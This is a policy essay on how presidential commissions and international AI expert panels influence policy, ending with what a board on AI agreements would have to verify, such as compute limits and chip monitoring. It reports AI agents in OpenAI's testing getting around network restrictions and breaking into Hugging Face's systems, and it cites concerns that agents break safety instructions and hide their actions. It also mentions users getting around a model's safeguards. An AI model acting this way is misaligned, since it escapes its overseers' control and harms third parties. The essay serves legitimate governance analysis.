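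In the abstract of *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama explains these results by arguing that a bipartisan report gives politicians a "focal point", a single proposal to gather around when many would otherwise compete. In *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, Miller and Reeves (2017) ran four survey experiments and found that presidents won no more approval by delegating to a commission than by acting alone, and that people didn't expect the resulting policies to work better. These findings offer little support for a simpler version of Tama's idea, in which voters trust commissions more than presidents. His own theory could still be right, since it depends mainly on how politicians react to a finished report.

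### Earlier counts and Zegart's doubts

Thomas Wolanin had already studied the 99 presidential advisory commissions from 1945, Truman's first year in office, to 1973, the end of Nixon's first term. According to Hagenstein, Wolanin found that presidents publicly supported significant recommendations from 68% of these commissions and that the government carried out significant recommendations from 58%. These are percentages of commissions, whereas Tama's are percentages of recommendations, so they don't show that commissions were more influential before 1973.

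Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, used Wolanin's work to argue for a new commission. When presidents proposed laws based on a commission's advice, Congress passed over 80% of them, compared with 46% of all the presidents' domestic proposals. This comparison may overstate the commissions' influence, because presidents chose which recommendations to send to Congress and probably left out the ones with no chance.

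Wolanin ranked five purposes for appointing commissions by how often presidents had them in mind. Working out what to do came first, followed by winning support for plans the president already had. Avoiding an issue came last, though many people believe that governments appoint commissions to put off a decision.

Amy Zegart also challenged the delay theory. Her 2004 article *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* sorts commissions into three types by purpose. Agenda commissions try to win over the public, information commissions give officials facts and ideas, and political constellation commissions help rival groups reach a compromise. Delay can't explain why presidents create such different bodies, though it may sometimes be a motive.

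An options assessment for AI agreements would be closest to Zegart's second type, for which Tama's adoption measure is a poor fit. A board that compared four control regimes without choosing one would have no main recommendation to count. It would score zero even if officials dropped an unworkable treaty proposal after reading its report. The adoption figures are therefore most informative about boards that act as advocates.

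KPBS (2010) reported Zegart's view that commissions have almost no value for policy, though they can be useful politically. She separately studied 12 major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 9/11 attacks. Most had called for similar reforms, but little had happened.

In his reply to reviewers, Tama gave two reasons why his conclusions differed from Zegart's. She asked whether agencies had carried out the reforms, while he asked only whether the government had adopted them. She also studied the 1990s, when most intelligence commissions worked without a major crisis. Both explanations are plausible, and the first matters a great deal for arms control, where a country can sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out.

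### Advisory committees that continue from year to year

Nobody has produced similar adoption figures for standing bodies as a group, but Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, studied who sits on federal advisory committees and when agencies use them. They randomly sampled 2,500 of the 334,248 people who served between 1997 and 2017, and estimated the politics of 1,081 from their campaign donations. The rest of the sample had not donated enough for an estimate and may be less partisan.

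Committee members leaned toward the president's party, although the law requires balance. The expected position of a new member differed between Presidents Obama and George W. Bush by about the distance between a moderate Republican senator and a former head of the Democratic National Committee.

Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies use policy committees more when the president and the career staff disagree. An agency with liberal staff held about 14 more committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 28. The average was 24 meetings a year.

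Because a committee can meet without influencing policy, Feinstein and Hemel added four case histories. In 1993 a committee on women in the military recommended opening combat aviation to women, against the wishes of the Air Force's top general, and the defense secretary adopted the substance of its advice within days. The next Republican administration let the committee's charter lapse, then revived the committee with at most 15 members instead of about 35. A committee on lead poisoning also helped political appointees overcome resistance from their staff. Immigration officials defeated a third committee's attempt at reform, and the fourth case was still undecided.

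Presidents may follow advice from people they chose for sharing their views. If a president who wanted an AI treaty appointed a sympathetic board and then adopted its plan, a count of adopted recommendations would make the board look highly influential.

### An AI board after an incident and in a quiet year

Suppose an AI agent disables hospital computers in several countries, and the president then appoints a board to assess limits on large training runs. Now suppose the president appoints the same board in a year without such an incident. In both cases, the board makes six main recommendations.

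The results below use FDD's averages as probabilities. The second-to-last row assumes that the government decides on each recommendation separately, and the last row assumes that it accepts or rejects the report as a whole.

| | After an incident | In a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption for each recommendation | 50% | 31% |
| Expected number adopted | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Chance that none is adopted, if decided separately | 2% | 11% |
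| Chance that none is adopted, if decided as a whole | 50% | 69% |

On average, a board appointed after an incident gets about one more of its six recommendations adopted than a board appointed in a quiet year. If the government decides on each recommendation separately, the post-incident board gets more adopted about 65% of the time, and the quiet-year board does better about 16% of the time. If the government accepts or rejects each report as a whole, the post-incident board does better about 35% of the time, and the boards tie half the time.

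The 19-point gap is also uncertain. If about half of the 51 commissions followed a crisis, and adoption rates within each group had a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 10 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 38 points. The quiet-year board might do better than 31%, since the president appointed it and gave it a narrow question, but the averages don't measure how much either feature would add.

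A board that works in a quiet year may also become useful later. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a national homeland security agency, and almost nobody paid attention. After the 9/11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the proposal into a bill, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. That was 22 months after the report, just inside Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come in 2003, the report would have counted as a failure on this proposal.

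This is a good reason to work out the options for AI before an incident. A board appointed afterwards will get more attention but have less time to test whether inspectors can find a hidden data center.

### Commissions are not appointed at random

Researchers would ideally measure the effect of commissions by comparing similar crises with and without one, but Tama's sample contains only crises that produced a commission. Disasters create pressure for reform, so some reform would often have followed even without a commission. For example, Congress passed the Patriot Act, a major expansion of counterterrorism powers, six weeks after 9/11 without waiting for a commission.

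Political motives also affect whether a commission is appointed. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, a study of British inquiries, found that the decision to appoint one after a crisis depended strongly on media attention, the government's popularity and short-term efforts to avoid blame. This could bias estimates of commissions' influence in either direction. Commissions may look weak if governments appoint them to escape criticism and then ignore their reports, or strong if officials appoint them to win outside support for a settled plan. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, for example, sponsored a commission on the 1983 bombing of US Marines in Beirut partly to advance reforms he already favored.

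However, a commission appointed for political reasons can still change policy. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, describes how President Bush appointed a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons while trying to protect his re-election campaign. The commission helped bring about major intelligence reforms.

Case histories are better evidence than statistical averages of whether a commission caused a policy change. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the 9/11 Commission's plan for a director of national intelligence. Public support for the plan overcame their opposition, so the commission did more than endorse what the government already wanted.

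### Influential advice can be wrong

Tama deliberately did not measure the quality of recommendations. A commission counts as influential if the government adopts its advice, even if the advice is bad or the reform fails. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score, but Zegart argued that its reforms had accomplished little, and the former intelligence official Paul Pillar considered its work flawed and politicized. Congress also gave the new director of national intelligence less power over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted.

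Influential arms control reports have also contained errors. The 1958 Geneva report guided negotiators for three years, even though its main method of identifying earthquakes was unreliable. Mistakes do more damage when a report is influential, so a convener who makes a board more likely to be heard also has more reason to pay for independent checks on its work.

Secret boards are probably underrepresented in these studies. Wolanin's definition of a presidential commission requires a public report. Tama's doesn't, but a researcher can hardly find a board whose existence is classified, or check what happened to its recommendations, and so could miss a secret body like the Bethe panel of 1958. Nobody knows whether secret boards are more influential on average, so it is unclear whether leaving them out makes boards look more or less influential than they are.

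Most of the commissions that Tama discusses in detail concerned terrorist attacks, intelligence agencies or American military policy. The president or Congress could adopt their main proposals without the consent of a rival country. On AI, the government could adopt a board's entire plan within two years and still have no international agreement. The Board of Consultants would do well if judged by adoption, because the United States took up a version of its plan, but the Soviet Union never accepted it.

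## International expert panels on AI since 2023

Unlike the US commissions, the three international panels that have reported on AI since 2023 advise many governments at once. The UN secretary-general appointed an advisory body on how to govern AI, a group of governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel that reports every year. All three work from public evidence. Only the advisory body worked mainly on governance options, while the others have mostly assessed the dangers of AI.

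### The UN's advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. He asked technologists and academics to recommend ways to govern AI safely, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The body's 39 members published an interim report that December, collected comments on it, and delivered their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

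They began with the jobs that international governance might have to do. Their interim list ran from regular scientific assessment and shared technical standards to monitoring risks and enforcing binding rules. In the final report they made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a regular policy dialogue among governments
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network to train officials and researchers
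5. a global fund for countries that lack computing power and skills
6. a framework for sharing data
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The members also discussed an international agency that could monitor, verify and enforce limits on AI. They decided not to recommend one yet, but wrote that states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This was the closest they came to a control regime. They didn't work out what the agency's inspectors would look for or how often they would find it, so a negotiator would learn little from the report about whether a limit on training runs could work.

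Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, three days after the final report came out, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. Under Tama's two-year rule, both recommendations would count as adopted. Governments did less on the other five. In the Compact, for example, they asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI training and infrastructure but did not create the fund.

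Drafts of the Compact had already included a panel and a dialogue, so these cannot be credited entirely to the final report. Both proposals also required little of governments. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that the panel cannot set rules or prescribe policy and that the dialogue cannot regulate or enforce.

### A yearly report on the danger

Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park mandated a series of scientific reports on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the text, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments could therefore comment through their nominees but could not veto any of the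 text.

The International AI Safety Report summarizes evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and which safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It covers how well developers can test a model for dangerous skills, for example, but does not compare treaties. Leaving out recommendations probably helps keep so many governments involved, since they can support a summary of the science without committing to any policy.

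An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Because AI changes substantially within a year, the writers also published two shorter updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

At a February 2026 session on the report, Bengio named autonomous agents as a major new risk. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes these as AI systems that can work for long periods, log in to accounts, use the internet and interact with one another with little human oversight. Within a few months, agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. Bengio's warning was good but too general to show people where to look for such problems.

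### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Secretary-General António Guterres picked 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two members of any nationality. Members serve three-year terms as individuals. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

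According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity. But governments wanted different things from it. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain stressed scientific rigor, China asked the panel to put capacity-building first, and Ukraine worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

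The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 virtual meetings. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting. In the report, the panel (2026) warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. The report also covered health, jobs, child safety, languages and elections, a much wider range of topics than the Safety Report.

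The pages on existing rules are probably the most useful to someone designing an agreement. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that these instruments rarely include measures of their own effectiveness. An assessment of governance options would need such evidence, which the panel could not supply. The panel came close to making a recommendation when it called a UN platform for talks among AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

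Guterres was free to go further, and said, "Our message to governments is simple: do not wait" (Abdulla, 2026, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*). He did not specify which agreement governments should make.

Some of the report is already out of date. The panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, but in November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded.

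### How fast an open panel can respond

Besides its annual report, the panel may publish short "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are needed. The first concerned an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had directed the individual steps. The dates give a rough measure of the panel's speed:

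| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 38-page technical report | 41 |
| By 30 August | Outside investigators publish their findings | 45 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 67 |

The first three dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), and MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

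The panel released its brief less than four weeks after OpenAI's report. That is quick for 40 people spread around the world, and it suggests that the companies' own timetable caused most of the delay. However, the panel may have started drafting before the report, and the release date also reflects the UN's calendar, since world leaders were gathering in New York. The brief was an "advance unedited version", and a brief on one incident takes much less work than an options assessment.

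In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The immediate one was about neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of human control, but wrote that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable systems.

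The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, with methods such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The UN's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes these methods as options for decision-makers. In Pielke's terms, the panel acted as an honest broker here, though it set out practices for running AI safely and did not compare international agreements.

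Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the incident. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel made a company's failure of oversight look like a technical mystery. They would rely more on making companies legally liable. The panel discussed liability and poor security too, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

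The emphasis matters for governance. If careless security caused the break-in, better containment and the threat of lawsuits might prevent the next one. If the training methods caused it, governments have a stronger reason to consider limits on training itself. One incident isn't enough to settle which explanation is right, and both may have contributed.

The members also differ in how they speak about the danger. The day after the brief came out, several warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

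### How much say should governments have?

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the UN panel's. The label "IPCC for AI" is therefore misleading on the point that matters most here. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that both supporters and critics were quick to apply it to the panel.

| Panel | Who writes | What governments can do to the text | Danger or options |
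|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body | 39 individuals | No approval | Mostly options for new institutions |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Comment through nominees | Danger and technical safeguards |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individuals | No approval | Danger and benefits, with some options in its brief |

During the negotiations, states disagreed over how much influence governments should have on the UN's AI panel. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side, a bloc of 134 developing countries, in UN negotiations on AI.

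The argument for independence is that scientists need to be free to report things governments dislike. Independence also saves time, which matters because governments can't wait years for advice on AI. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, and a similar body on biodiversity takes about three, partly because governments review the drafts.

The argument for involving governments is that they tend to ignore reports they had no part in. Unlike the VEREX delegates, the UN panel's members do not represent governments, and one of the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement voted against appointing them.

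While the negotiations were still going on, Morse and colleagues at Oxford proposed a compromise design that drew on experience with nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. A small expert committee would write the reports with the help of working groups, and a council of states could review the reports and add footnotes. Two further councils would bring in industry and civil society, according to *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry.

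Footnotes could let a government record its objection without removing the finding, and negotiators would know in advance which states disputed what. But a footnote from the United States or China might be enough to make a finding politically unusable, and the review would take time.

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on scientific assessments proposed two separate reports on AI. The UN would lead a broad report on AI's effects, with its member states deeply involved. Independent scientists would write a more technical report each year on the risks of advanced AI. The paper argued that no single process could be fast and technically deep while also having the support of nearly every government.

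There are now two reports, as Carnegie wanted, but with a different division of labor. The UN panel is at least as independent of governments as the Safety Report, and it also covers the risks of advanced AI. Bengio helps lead both. The UN panel also took one of its main ideas from the Safety Report, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports about a danger is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

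Independence seems better for assessing danger, since whether an agent can escape its test environment doesn't depend on what any government thinks. But a panel assessing options needs to know which inspections states would accept, since feasibility depends partly on that, and it can't find out without asking them. A body like the Oxford council could do this for a board on AI agreements, provided the states commented on the options but not on the technical estimates.

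The UN panel's independence also requires rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts and handling disagreement. The resolution did not set these rules because governments could not agree on them. According to Oweke, that leaves the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules and then apply them. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides such matters.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

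Criticism of the independence of the UN Scientific Panel on AI began a week after its first report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel names its donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel's members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the report contained no individual declarations.

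Tucker and colleagues say plainly that this is no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Their complaint is that readers have to take its independence on trust. They point to other bodies that handle the problem in different ways:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
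- The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

They favor the first approach, along with rules on when a member must step aside and a pooled fund so that no single donor pays for a particular report. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

They also found that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on results from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel also reports a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not show who disagreed about what. Members' public remarks in September suggest that readers would learn something from those disagreements.

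The dispute grew on 25 September, four days after the brief, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's general defense of the panel is that members must disclose their interests, serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

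Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which way they would bias one. An investor in an AI company might want the panel to play down the danger, to avoid regulation. The same investor might benefit from alarming accounts of how powerful the company's models are, and Tucker, Dignum and Ericson accuse AI companies of using such accounts as advertising. Published declarations would at least let readers look for a pattern. By Oweke's count, the panel also has four members who work mainly for large American technology companies, and their interests are easier to see.

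The UN itself could also influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to be entrusted with supporting the panel, because UN agencies compete for money and authority over AI. That office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

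Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres, who chose the 40 names for the panel, is leaving office. The members' terms run until early 2029, so his successor will probably choose the next list. If the panel has no firm rules by then, its independence will depend a good deal on who the successor is.

### Judging panels this young

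The dates, membership and sources, which are easy to check at this stage, show that an open international panel can produce a broad report in four months and, once it has evidence, a short one in under four weeks. They also show that governments will accept a panel that cannot tell them what to do.

The scientific panel has published only one preliminary report and one unedited brief, so it is too early to say whether governments act on its findings. Even if an agreement follows, it will be hard to separate the panel's influence from that of the OpenAI incident, which had been in the news for two months before the brief appeared. The panel's accuracy is also hard to judge, because new evidence has had little time to expose mistakes in the way it later did with the 1958 Geneva report.

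### What the panels cannot see

The General Assembly limited the scientific panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel interprets this strictly and also excludes military-related malicious uses of chemical and biological technology. A study of international agreements would soon reach this limit, because a state's main reason to hide a training run might well be military.

Even without the limit, the panel wouldn't get secret intelligence about such runs, because its members include citizens of the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

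Limited access to company data is a more immediate problem. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, after a report that users could get around one model's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic disputed the claim but shut off both models worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, the day before the UN panel published its report. The panel would have needed the department's evidence and Anthropic's test results to judge who was right.

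For its September brief, the panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and METR's investigation. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that executives at other AI companies had been calling on OpenAI to release more since July. METR's team of three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to a summary that Pacifici (2026) reposted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could redact the findings, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

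METR's visit to OpenAI suggests a way for an international panel to see more without security clearances. A few members with no ties to the company's competitors could inspect records on site and report their findings to the rest of the panel. But OpenAI agreed to the visit, and the UN panel has no power to force a company to allow one.

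## What a board on international AI agreements would have to examine

No international panel on AI has compared possible agreements in detail. A board given that job could start from researchers' existing proposals, which range from shared safety guidelines to a worldwide halt. The more a country would give up under an agreement, the more it needs to know about how violations would be detected.

### Four kinds of agreement

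| Agreement | What countries would promise | What a board would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shared guidelines and incident notices | To follow common safety practices and tell each other about serious incidents | Which incidents matter abroad, and whether governments hear of them in time |
| Agreed pacing of automated AI research | To move people and chips away from the riskiest research once it passes a threshold | How much AI is speeding up research, and whether outsiders could see the move |
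| Monitored limits on computing | To ban or license training runs above a certain size | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| A halt to superintelligence | To stop all work toward AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task | Everything above, and whether inspectors could detect banned research |

Guidelines would be the easiest to negotiate because they require no inspections. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress. A promise to notify other countries of incidents would do little without domestic reporting rules, because a government can pass on only the incidents it hears about. IFP notes that neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced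 in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A board would have to check whether each country has a similar rule.

The demand for pacing comes partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing because they were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. IFP found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in which governments and companies would name the activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or getting existing AI to more users. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

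MIRI wants a halt, and its draft agreement would both limit computing and ban research that advances toward superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblowers as part of the enforcement. A board would have to judge whether those methods could expose a small team working on better algorithms, since counting chips would not. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the US lead, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections.

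Which of these agreements are possible will depend partly on how good verification is. IFP warns that with today's tools, a reliable international deal would probably need large-scale inspections or closed data centers, so "pacing" could end up meaning a pause.

### What evaluators found in private files

A pacing agreement needs a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and AI companies hold the best evidence. Useful figures include how a company divides its chips between research and customers, and how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. IFP found that US law requires companies to publish very little of this.

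METR has been able to compare some of the public and private evidence, because its staff could read a fuller internal version of the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August with redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

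Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't overturn the main conclusion, but a negotiator thinking of relying on that monitoring would want to know. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

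Anthropic's public and private statements about research speed also differed. In public, the company wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

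That review was part of a longer investigation in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In August, by contrast, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up. Private access didn't settle the matter, and METR's estimate based on benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

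Readers can't check much of what such a board would examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The evaluators could still state their overall conclusions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. A board with a classified annex could publish a similar table.

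Withheld facts don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of AI agents going rogue inside four companies. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Two investigations are too few to be sure, but companies may guard facts about the speed of research most closely, because a rival could profit from them, and a pacing agreement would depend on those same facts.

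### A computing limit, question by question

The computing limit is the easiest option to test because MIRI's draft gives numbers for it. The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal.

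A board would have to take the questions in roughly this order, because each answer affects the next:

1. How large a training run is dangerous?
2. How many chips does a run of that size need, and for how long?
3. How many chips could a country hide?
4. Can monitors tell what the declared chips are doing?
5. How soon would other countries notice a violation, and what could they still do about it?
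6. What would the limit cost, and which countries would accept it?

MIRI admits that nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, so it set its proposed limit low. The dangerous size also shrinks over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given skill halves every year. After three years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes eight times as much computing today. A board would therefore have to recommend a schedule for lowering the limit, or a ban on some research into algorithms.

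The second question is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a round figure for a modern AI chip. The table shows the time needed to reach each limit.

| Limit in operations | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 32 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

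One hundred chips could reach MIRI's limit in under four months. They would fit in a few racks, so satellites would be unlikely to pick out the building. MIRI argues that verification is practical because frontier AI takes thousands of specialized chips, but only runs far larger than the smallest ones it wants to ban need that many. A small violation may not matter much, since MIRI left a wide margin of safety, but a board would have to decide how large a violation would matter.

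At this limit, most of the work would be counting chips rather than looking for buildings. MIRI proposes combining supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. If the world has 10 million such chips and the records account for 99% of them, 100,000 are missing. A country that had obtained 1,000 of those could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶. A higher limit would therefore be much easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous models.

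For declared chips, monitors first have to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. IFP describes four methods:

- **Meters** on a data center's power supply and other equipment could show what type of work the chips are doing.
- **Secure features in the chips** could confirm facts about their use without revealing the data.
- **Spot checks** would rerun a small part of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
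- **An AI inspector** could read sensitive records, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Spot checks are statistically promising. If 1% of a data center's jobs are forbidden and monitors rerun 300 jobs at random, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden job (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that every job is on record and that a rerun always exposes a forbidden one. Spot checks also can't detect jobs run on undeclared chips. None of the four methods is mature, and IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology.

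Even monitoring that works can be too slow. If a forbidden training run takes 12 days and other countries need a month to confirm their suspicions, the model will already exist, and its owner can copy it to another country before anyone seizes the chips.

### Which facts are secret, and who could see them

A board could answer only a small part of this from public evidence alone. The table sorts the facts roughly by who holds them. In a paired arrangement, a public panel and a smaller panel with security clearances work through the same list of questions.

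| Question | Public facts | Classified facts | Commercial secrets | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large a run is dangerous? | Sizes and test scores of published models | Tests of weapons-related skills | Training methods, unreleased models | Paired panels |
| How many chips does it need? | Chip speeds, published methods | Few | The efficiency that companies achieve | Public panel |
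| How many could a country hide? | Known data centers, estimates of production | Intelligence on secret sites and smuggling | Sales and customer records | Cleared panel |
| What are declared chips doing? | Published monitoring methods and trials | Ways that spies could defeat the monitors | Chip designs, records of jobs | Paired panels |
| How soon would others notice? | Experience with earlier treaties | How fast agencies find hidden sites | Few | Cleared panel |
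| What would it cost, and who would accept it? | Economic studies, official positions | Reports on what governments want in private | Companies' costs and plans | Paired panels |

The public panel could publish how long a forbidden run would take with many different numbers of hidden chips, as in the earlier table. The cleared panel would then tell officials which number the intelligence supports. Foreign governments could check the public calculation and use their own estimates of how many chips a rival can hide, without having to trust anyone else's secret intelligence.

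To see the commercial secrets, both panels would need either a legal power to demand records or visits like METR's.

### A secret finding about cryptography

Some classified facts could affect whether the monitoring equipment can be trusted. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

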